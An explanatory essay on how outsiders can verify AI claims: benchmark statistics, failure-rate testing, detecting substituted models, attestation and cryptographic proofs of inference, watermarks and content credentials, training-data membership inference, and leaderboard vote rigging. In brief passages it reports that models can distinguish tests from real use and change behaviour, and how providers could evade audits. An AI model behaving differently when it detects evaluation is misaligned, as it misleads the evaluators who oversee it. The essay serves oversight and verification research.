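Other conclusions depend on statistics that most readers can't assess. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. It divided the task into five stages and treated each as a separate experiment, which required stronger evidence for each one. It reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined improvement was significant. Rerunning the experiment would not settle the disagreement, but a reader could ask a statistician which analysis makes more sense.

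The choice of measure also affects the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Google test of 544 prompts that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and variants.

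If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Both figures can be true of the same model. The single-attempt figure is useful to someone who asks one question and can check the answer, but a business that wants to automate a task would care more about consistency.

Neither figure is the error rate in everyday use, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. They published about 20% of the prompts, and a lay person can mark the answers to many of these herself. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also offered $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that defeat leading models. Outsiders can therefore look for new failures without seeing the private prompts.

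### How many tests does it take to find a failure?

An outsider who can't get a company's records can still test the system. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests of a certain kind. One trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester has to make that probability no larger than 0.05. This requires

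*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small *p*, dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer.

The table adds the cost and the reading time. It uses the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $40 per million it produces. It assumes each trial sends the model 500 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and a person needs two minutes to judge each answer.

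| The model fails once in | Trials needed | Cost of access | Time to judge the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 29 | $1.28 | 1 hour |
| 100 requests | 299 | $13 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 requests | 2,995 | $132 | 100 hours |
| 10,000 requests | 29,956 | $1,318 | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000,000 requests | about 3 million | $132,000 | 100,000 hours |

Over a weekend, one person could look for a failure that happens once in 100 requests. Ten people in a newsroom could look for one that happens once in 1,000 if each spent ten hours reading answers. For a rate of one in 10,000, the reading would take one person about six months of full-time work, so a laboratory would probably have another AI model score the answers and have people check a sample. People and AI judges also overlook failures. If they notice only half, a tester looking for a one-in-100 failure needs 598 trials instead of 299.

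The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the claim is about. Sending the same question 299 times tests only that question. An outsider doesn't know what the system's users ask, and short English prompts won't reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations or in Welsh. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Good answers in a test may therefore be weak evidence of how the system behaves in real use.

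How much a failure proves depends on what the company claimed. A single genuine failure refutes the claim that a model never helps with a certain kind of request, but not the claim that it refuses 99% of such requests. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about three times in 299 trials. Seven or more failures would be better evidence against the 99% claim, since such a model would produce that many only about 3% of the time. The company could still reply that the outsider's requests were harder than its own, and checking that would require the company's original prompts.

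If a tester sends a model 299 requests of one kind and sees no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 1% of such requests. No number of trials can show that it never fails. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing 29,956 trials in a row. If people sent it a million such requests a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

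### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. A tester can keep the version fixed, choose every setting and publish all the outputs. Rerunning a published test on such a model is therefore a delegated check. The tester can also use private questions without showing them to the developer, which reduces the risk that they leak.

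With a closed model, the tester has to send requests to the provider's computers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model. Chan mentions code-davinci-002, an early version of GPT-3.5 that outside researchers could no longer test by 2024. Outsiders can't repeat published comparisons with that model. A developer can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights makes only some claims checkable. Outsiders may be able to rerun a test and confirm that the model scores 90%, but they can't tell whether it saw the questions during training unless the developer also publishes the training data. The largest models need expensive hardware, so fewer people can rerun tests on them.

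Testers also have to be sure that they are running the same system the company's claim describes. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* notes that a downloadable model may exist in several versions under one name, including compressed copies and copies that someone has trained further. A finished chatbot may add instructions, search tools and filters to the model, so a test of the downloaded file may not predict how the chatbot will answer.

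## Is the system that was tested the one people use?

A test score describes the system the testers ran. Someone who reads the score and then opens a chatbot sees only text, and can't tell whether the tested system wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging this from the text alone is unreliable, even when the answers are good.

Providers have reasons to run a different system from the one that was tested. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that large models are expensive, so a provider can save money by substituting a smaller one or a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. A busy provider may also send some requests to a different model. Song (2026) lists other ways to save in *FlashProve-Next*, such as dropping the early part of a long conversation, cutting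 the time a model spends reasoning, or reusing the answer to a similar request. Users can't confirm which model they are getting, and Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves.

### Comparing answers with a reference

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues gave three models a hidden instruction to say they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the models mostly did. Answers to questions about a model's size or whether it was compressed were correct less than 5% of the time.

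Statistics offer a better check. A single answer reveals little, because a chatbot's answers vary, but many answers to the same prompt form a pattern that differs from model to model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
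2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions where both have the same word or piece of a word.
4. Calculate the gap between the two sets of answers: average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.
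5. Shuffle all the answers into two new sets, recalculate the gap, and repeat this many times. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value, the probability of such a gap if both sets came from the same model.

If the p-value is below 5%, the tester concludes that the models differ.

Suppose a tester requests the weather in three words. The trusted copy returns "cold and wet" and "cold and grey", while the service returns "mild and dry" and "mild but dry". The two answers within each set share two words, and answers from different sets share half a word on average, so the gap is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The only two other ways to divide the four answers into pairs both give −1.5. The real division has the largest gap, but if the two systems were the same, this would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is one in three. With four answers from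 each system, there would be 35 possible divisions, and the p-value could fall to about 3%.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4% across the alterations. It nearly always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it missed a quarter of the switches between the large and small versions of Llama 3.1.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test would flag one or two of the 31 even if all of them ran Meta's model correctly, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. The differences don't prove dishonesty, since setting up a model incorrectly also changes its answers.

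### When the comparison fails

A provider can avoid detection by substituting another model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When the compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version. That rate is far below the median that Gao and colleagues had reported.

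An honest provider can also fail the test. Different software and hardware round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change a word and everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

Newer tests address some of these problems. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of what a model knows and compares the model's most likely answers, which ordinary software changes alter much less often. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for relays, which pass users' requests on to other companies' models. The test covers 16 models from 10 families and also estimates what share of requests a relay sends to a substitute.

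All of these comparisons need a trusted reference. For a model with published weights, a tester can run a copy, which makes the comparison a delegated check. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive method that ranks each answer from the service against about 100 answers from a local copy, but it needs the probabilities the local model gave to each word. Outsiders can't run a copy of a closed model. *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies models by the software tools they choose, states that its test can't be applied to a closed model without a trusted source of reference answers.

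A user of a closed model can still compare the service with its own past answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that searches for prompts whose answers change greatly when the model changes slightly, then repeats those prompts from time to time. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the text of the answers. It could show that a model changed between March and June, but not whether either version was the one described in the system card.

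### Asking for evidence after the answer

Voting researchers faced a similar problem with computers that might encrypt the wrong vote. They addressed it with the Benaloh challenge, which requires the computer to encrypt a ballot before the voter tells it whether to cast or test that ballot.

If voters audit each ballot with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that a computer alters *k* ballots without any audit exposing it is

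(1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

With *q* = 5%, that is 0.6% for 100 ballots and 77% for five.

The same order of events would suit AI. The user's software would wait until the provider had sent an answer, then decide at random whether to demand evidence of which model wrote it. Audits would also waste less than they do in voting, because a user can keep an audited answer, while a voter has to discard a ballot she has tested.

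The formula holds only if audits look like real use. Suppose a provider can recognise half of the audits and uses the advertised model for those. Its chance of making 100 substitutions without being caught at *q* = 5% rises from 0.6% to about 7%. If it can recognise every audit, it will never be caught. The statistical tests are vulnerable to this because they send the same fragment of Wikipedia ten times, which few real customers do. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could send known test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

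Some AI models can themselves distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models did this from transcripts, and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditing ordinary requests after the provider has answered them avoids both problems, but the provider then needs a way to show which model it used.

### Attestation and private AI processing

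One kind of evidence is attestation, a signed statement from computer hardware about the software it is running. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, a service launched in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that the service uses personal data only to answer the request, keeps none of it afterwards, and gives nobody access to it, including Apple's staff.

In Apple's description of the service, a user's device checks the servers before sending them anything. Each server's security chip records a fingerprint of the software the server has started. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same one. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key Apple has certified. The device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of software releases, which Apple can add to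 but can't secretly rewrite. It then encrypts the request so only servers that passed the check can read it.

The device can check that a server runs a listed release, but not whether that release protects privacy. Researchers can examine that themselves, because Apple has committed to publishing the software of every production release and provides tools for running it on a Mac, along with the source code of some parts. They can look for code that stores conversations, for example. Most users rely on researchers for this check. The log is a public record, like a bulletin board in voting, and without it Apple could show researchers one program and run another.

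Users still have to trust the hardware maker, because the signature shows only that someone used a certified key. If Apple certified a chip that signed false fingerprints, or an attacker extracted the key from a genuine chip and signed them with it, the user's device would accept them. Apple says that it inspects the servers' components during manufacture and that an outside observer monitors part of the process, but everyone else has to take this on the word of experts. Apple also makes the device that does the checking. An iPhone owner can't replace the part of the phone that checks Apple's servers, whereas a voter can check an election with a rival party's software.

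When the provider and the hardware maker are separate companies, attestation makes it harder for the provider to cheat alone. Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one and found that the chip's protection slowed its output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. They describe this as shifting trust from the provider's honesty to the manufacturer's integrity. Song adds that the method depends on the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as its timing.

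### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights that prevents the provider from switching weights later. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produced that answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

Such proofs would be useless if checking one took as much work as running the model. A method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how checking can be cheaper. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider says that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*:

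| *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 4, 10 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 10, 20 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and multiplies *B* by them to get 6 and 38. Multiplying *A* by that result gives 82 and 170. Multiplying *C* directly by 3 and 7 also gives 82 and 170, so the answer passes. If the provider had written 21 instead of 20, the last number would have been 177.

Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million. As in the Benaloh challenge, the provider has to state *C* before it learns the random numbers. Full proof systems use related random checks on values the provider has committed to, so the checker doesn't need to see the model's weights.

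The largest model in these demonstrations is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic and its collaborators proved its output with FlashProve, a prototype released in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system, which proves longer texts from smaller models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
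| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing needed, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two teams compared their systems with different ways of running a model, so the ratios in the third row are only roughly comparable. Neither check needs a specialised AI chip. Progress has been fast. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes roughly nine seconds for the same number, at about 110 tokens a second. Anthropic still describes the work as "intermediate progress".

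Proving every answer would be expensive. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so a provider with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 a day. If users' software requested proofs for a random 1% of answers, the cost would fall to $640 a day. By the formula for ballots, a provider that substituted the model in 300 answers would have a 5% chance of going undetected.

Faster methods check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. But the check can miss errors outside that path, and the provider has to reveal the weights along it.

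### Proofs for a slightly different model

The rounding differences that disrupt statistical tests also interfere with proofs, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to a version that calculates in whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

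A proof about the whole-number version is useful only if the provider serves that version. If the safety tests used the original model, the user can't be sure the results apply to the system she is using. Evaluators would have to repeat the tests on the converted model.

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to work with models as providers run them now. It checks random samples of the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires more samples, and each proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. The system is at an early stage, and took 450 seconds to produce a proof with looser security settings for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

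The proof software needs checking too. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound but, according to Pogorelec, does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Someone has to compare them by hand, as with any formal proof whose statement might differ from its English description.

### What the proof is about

A commitment, which is a fingerprint of a model's weights, can show that the model people use is the one that was tested. If an evaluator receives proofs with the test answers, and a user later receives proofs that match the same commitment, both know that the same weights produced their answers. But a provider could give evaluators one commitment and customers another, then supply valid proofs to both while running two models. The commitment should therefore be in a public record, so that everyone sees the same one.

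The user also has to know what the proof covers. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover hidden instructions that a provider adds to each request, so Song's design commits to those too. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and the system would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Sable checks every token, where the reply stops, and the random choices between words.

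Even a complete proof establishes only that a particular model gave a particular output for a particular input, not that the output is true or fair. If a model recommends five times the correct dose of a drug, the provider can still prove that the model did so. If a lender's model treats two similar applicants differently because of where they live, each can receive a valid proof of her score. Song explicitly leaves out whether information from outside tools is true, so a proof can confirm that a chatbot's model processed a web page correctly even when the chatbot repeats a false statement from that page.

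## Can anyone check where content, training data and votes came from?

A proof of which model wrote an answer helps only people who already know that a model wrote it. Most text and pictures don't come with that information. A reader may want to know whether a person took a photograph, and an author may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book. A visitor to a public ranking of models may ask whether real people cast the votes. Like the club asking about Frank, they all want to know whether something belongs where it appears. The club could check its membership list, but a comparable list seldom exists for content, training data or online votes.

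### Can people tell by looking?

No register records everything humans have made, so most people judge content by its appearance, and they do it badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-made content. People did better than chance in only 2 of the 24 results for text and 3 of the 7 for images. In one of those two text results, participants were right about 85% of the time, but the researchers had warned them that their conversation partner might be a chatbot.

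The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another study, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combined video, sound and text were easier to detect than fakes that used only text or sound. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer systems are probably harder to recognise.

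Some of these errors come from a habit of assuming that a person made something. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study by Frank and colleagues in which participants consistently rated AI-made media as more likely to be human-made and often scored at or below chance. People may not realise how poor they are at spotting AI-made media. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that they remember the fakes they caught and never learn about the ones they missed.

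Groups may be better than individuals at spotting fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where members examine suspicious pictures together. If each of 101 people is right 55% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if a fake is so convincing that each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right 16% of the time. Pooling opinions therefore makes judgments of the most convincing fakes less accurate, unless members contribute evidence, such as an earlier copy of the picture.

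### Watermarks and signed credentials

AI providers can make detection easier by marking what their systems produce. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains one method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which one the model picks. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. The text looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can work out which words the watermark would have made more likely and test whether the text fits that pattern.

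A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose each choice is between two equally good words, and the key determines which one is used. Someone writing without the key will match it half the time. If a person rewrites half of the choices in a watermarked passage, the untouched half still matches the key, and so does half of the rest by luck, for a total of 75%. In a passage with 20 choices, that is 15 matches, which unmarked text would reach about 2% of the time. With 100 choices, it is 75 matches, which unmarked text would reach about three times in ten million.

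Factual text and computer code can be worded in fewer ways, so their watermark is weaker. Completely rewriting the text removes it. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can also avoid this kind of watermark, because they control the random numbers.

Files can carry a different kind of mark, a signed note called a content credential. Camera makers, editing programs and AI companies use a shared standard for these notes, C2PA. It works as follows:

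1. The camera or program writes a note about how it made or changed the file.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the content and adds this to the note.
3. It signs the note with a secret key, and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature and certificate.

If someone alters the picture afterwards, the fingerprints no longer match. But anyone can remove the whole note, for example by taking a screenshot. A valid credential also shows only what the signer recorded, so a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing an AI-made picture.

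### What a mark shows, and who can look for it

A watermark is evidence that an AI system handled the content, but not that it was the author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. Anthropic says the watermark may not be detectable when Claude corrects only grammar, because it chooses so few of the words. When Claude translates a person's essay, it chooses every word, so the translation would carry the full watermark.

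A missing mark shows very little about where content came from. The content may come from a person, an older model or a provider with a different key, or someone may have removed the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists re-saving, format conversion and heavy editing among the ways a mark can disappear.

Anyone can check a file for Claude's credentials themselves with a free tool. For text, however, Anthropic offers its watermark detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses. Other readers have to find one of these and trust its answer. The restriction helps protect the watermark, because someone who could test a text repeatedly could keep editing it until the mark disappeared. But it also means that a student whose school accuses her of using Claude can't run the test herself.

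A reader with an unmarked picture may have to try several companies' tools. Meta has released a research demonstration that checks for images from its own system, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026). Sharing the technology could reduce the number of tools. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners on SynthID.

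Most people will never open a checking tool, so they will see marks of a file's origin only if websites keep and display those marks. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The researcher Walter Pasquarelli, cited in *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), says people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, which gives platforms a commercial reason to leave such notices out.

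Viewers can also misread the notices. In a 2023 study, Feng and colleagues showed 595 people social media posts with provenance information. The information made participants more doubtful of deceptive posts, but they also came to distrust honest posts when a credential was incomplete or invalid. Credentials are often incomplete or invalid only because somebody used software that doesn't support the standard.

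### What European law now requires

The European Union now legally requires providers to make AI-generated text, images, sound and video recognisable to software as AI-made. Such marking used to be voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the requirement has applied to new AI systems since August 2, 2026, while systems already on the market had until December 2. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The law exempts systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied.

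The Commission's code is a voluntary guide to meeting this duty. Around 190 organisations signed it, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. The code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, for watermarking text. Officials are still developing common technical standards and rules for making different companies' detectors work together. For now, although the law requires marks, a reader with an unfamiliar text may not be able to find out whose mark to look for.

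Publishers have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty does not apply to text if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print such an article without telling readers that AI wrote it. The missing label would then be evidence that someone took editorial responsibility for the article, but not that a person wrote it.

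### Was my book in the training data?

Authors can consult one large public list. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. During the case it gave about 7 million files to the authors' lawyers. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains that the lawyers used these files to compile a list of eligible works, which anyone can search by title, author or book number. The list has more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them.

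A match shows that the lawyers found the book among the files Anthropic downloaded, and that the book has a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. It does not show that Anthropic trained a model on the book. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that the court certified the group of claimants for piracy, not for training. Lieff Cabraser, the authors' law firm, adds in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certified it had used nothing from the two libraries in any commercial model. Outsiders cannot check that statement.

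News reports differ on whether Anthropic trained Claude on the pirated books. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) said it did, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* said this was unclear. An author who finds her book on the settlement's list of books can't tell from it which report is right.

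A book's absence from the settlement list proves even less. The book may have been among the 7 million files but lacked a book number or wasn't registered in time. SFWA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement*, from an association of science fiction writers, adds that some downloads failed. The Atlantic magazine's searchable copy of LibGen doesn't settle whether Anthropic downloaded a particular book, because it dates from 2025 and Anthropic downloaded its copy in 2021.

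The public can see the list but not the files, so it can't repeat the matching. But each side had a reason to object to errors that favoured the other. The authors' lawyers wanted to include every eligible book, and Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each book beyond 500,000.

### Searching an open model's data

An author can get a more direct answer about a model whose developer publishes its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that compares a model's answer with all the text the model was trained on, which for one model comes to 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest runs of words that appear in both, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays up to ten documents containing each. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the institute has indexed the text in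 advance.

For example, OLMo generated the sentence "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the training data. A user can open the document and often follow a link to the original web page. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The same words may appear in thousands of other places, and the page may be wrong.

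The tool can also miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code in which the researchers had renamed variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, so the tool usually failed to rank the true source first on longer pieces of code.

If a developer publishes its training data, an author can find out whether the developer used her book by having someone search the data for a few of her sentences. This is a delegated check, and it doesn't require the model's answers. A company that keeps its data secret could run a similar tool for its customers, but they would have to trust that it searched everything.

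### Can statistics prove that a model saw a work?

Researchers have tried to find out what secret training data contains by studying the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and it usually assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. A *membership inference* test uses these probabilities to infer whether a text was in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference tests, which try to detect whether a model was trained on a particular work, can't provide convincing evidence against a commercial model. Such a test is convincing only if it rarely gives a positive result when the developer didn't use the work. Measuring that error rate requires knowing how the same model would have treated the work if it hadn't been trained on it. Outsiders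 can't find this out because they don't know what else was in the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model without the work.

Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, such as comparing the work with texts published after the model's training ended. But newer texts mention newer events, so a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Comparing texts from just before and just after the end of training reduces this effect, but it helps only authors who published in that short period. The developer may also have collected the training texts well before then.

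Another substitute is an unpublished draft. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a work changes other text on the internet. If J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne, a model that was never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. Anyone who compared the published text with a draft that used the other name would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the novels.

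They accept three kinds of evidence. An author can add a random string to her work before publishing it, which researchers call a canary. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in an article, and later asks a model how surprising it finds that number and 99 others drawn in the same way. If the model never saw the article, each of the 100 numbers is equally likely to come out as the least surprising. The real one will do so by luck only 1% of the time. In general, if the test accepts any of the top *k* places among *N* numbers, then

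chance of a false accusation ≤ *k*/*N*

A number planted in a text can show that a model was trained on it only if nobody copies the number elsewhere, so the number has to be meaningless and hard for human readers to see. A publisher can also watermark its text and look for traces in the model's output. The remaining option is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is the only method open to authors who published their books without marking them.

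Supporters of statistical tests have tried to answer the objection. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a text generator to write comparison texts in the author's style, corrects for differences between real and generated text, and reports few false accusations. This solves the shortage of comparison texts, but it may not solve the Harry Potter problem, because nobody has written reviews of the generated texts.

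The best evidence comes from an experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used the open OLMo data to repeat a stage of a model's training, which outsiders usually cannot do. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to add to the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the original, which was trained on the same data without these documents.

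Even with the twin, the test could seldom identify an individual document. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the documents the model had not seen, it caught only 3.8% of those the model had seen once. Suppose an author tests 1,000 documents and the developer used 100 of them. The test would find about 4 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the rest, so most of the flagged documents would not have been used. Adjusting the test for each type of document improved detection, to 31.4% at best. It caught most documents once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

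Collections were far easier to detect. The table shows how many matched pairs the test needed for an 80% chance of detecting training, with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model used for comparison | Pairs needed | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact twin | 13 | Nobody outside such an experiment |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 14 | Anyone able to repeat an open developer's training |
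| A version published before this stage of training | 87 | Anyone, if the developer releases one |

A newspaper with thousands of articles could meet these numbers, but it would also need similar articles that the developer definitely hadn't used. For closed models, it would usually lack the comparison model too, and without one the tests did little better than guessing. The results come from a single small model.

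The experiment also supports Zhang and colleagues in that the model got better at predicting scientific papers that the researchers had not added, because it had trained on similar ones. This effect was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a paper itself. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive result can't prove an individual copyright claim, because it can reflect similar texts. Statistical tests are therefore promising for large collections and open models, but an author can't rely on them to check whether a closed model trained on a single book.

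### Who votes on a leaderboard?

Public leaderboards rank AI models by visitors' votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a question and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. It gives each model a score, chosen so that the gaps between scores fit the votes:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

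A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their contests, and a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%.

The operators have published their method and batches of votes, so anyone can recompute scores to check the arithmetic. But because anyone may vote, there is no list of eligible voters. An outsider who sees 1,000 votes can't tell whether they came from 1,000 people, ten people or a program.

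Reversing a small lead takes few false votes. Suppose two models have been compared 10,000 times and the leader won 5,144 of the contests, a lead of 10 points. Another 289 votes for its rival would reverse that lead. But the site picks the pairs. If it shows 100 models equally often, each appears in 2% of contests, so a cheat would have to go through about 14,500 contests to cast those votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a way around this. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can help a favourite, for instance by lowering a close rival's score. In simulations, voting in every contest raised a model's rank more effectively than voting only when the model appeared. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection because a cheat can learn to recognise a model by its style. Huang, Nasr and colleagues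 (2025) similarly estimated that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking, and they worked with the site's operators on defences such as better detection of automated voting. These studies show that cheating is possible, but they don't show that anyone has done it, and outsiders lack the records to find out.

Developers can also influence a ranking without false votes by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test several versions and publish only the best result. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score by 5 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this if the site kept testing the same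 model.

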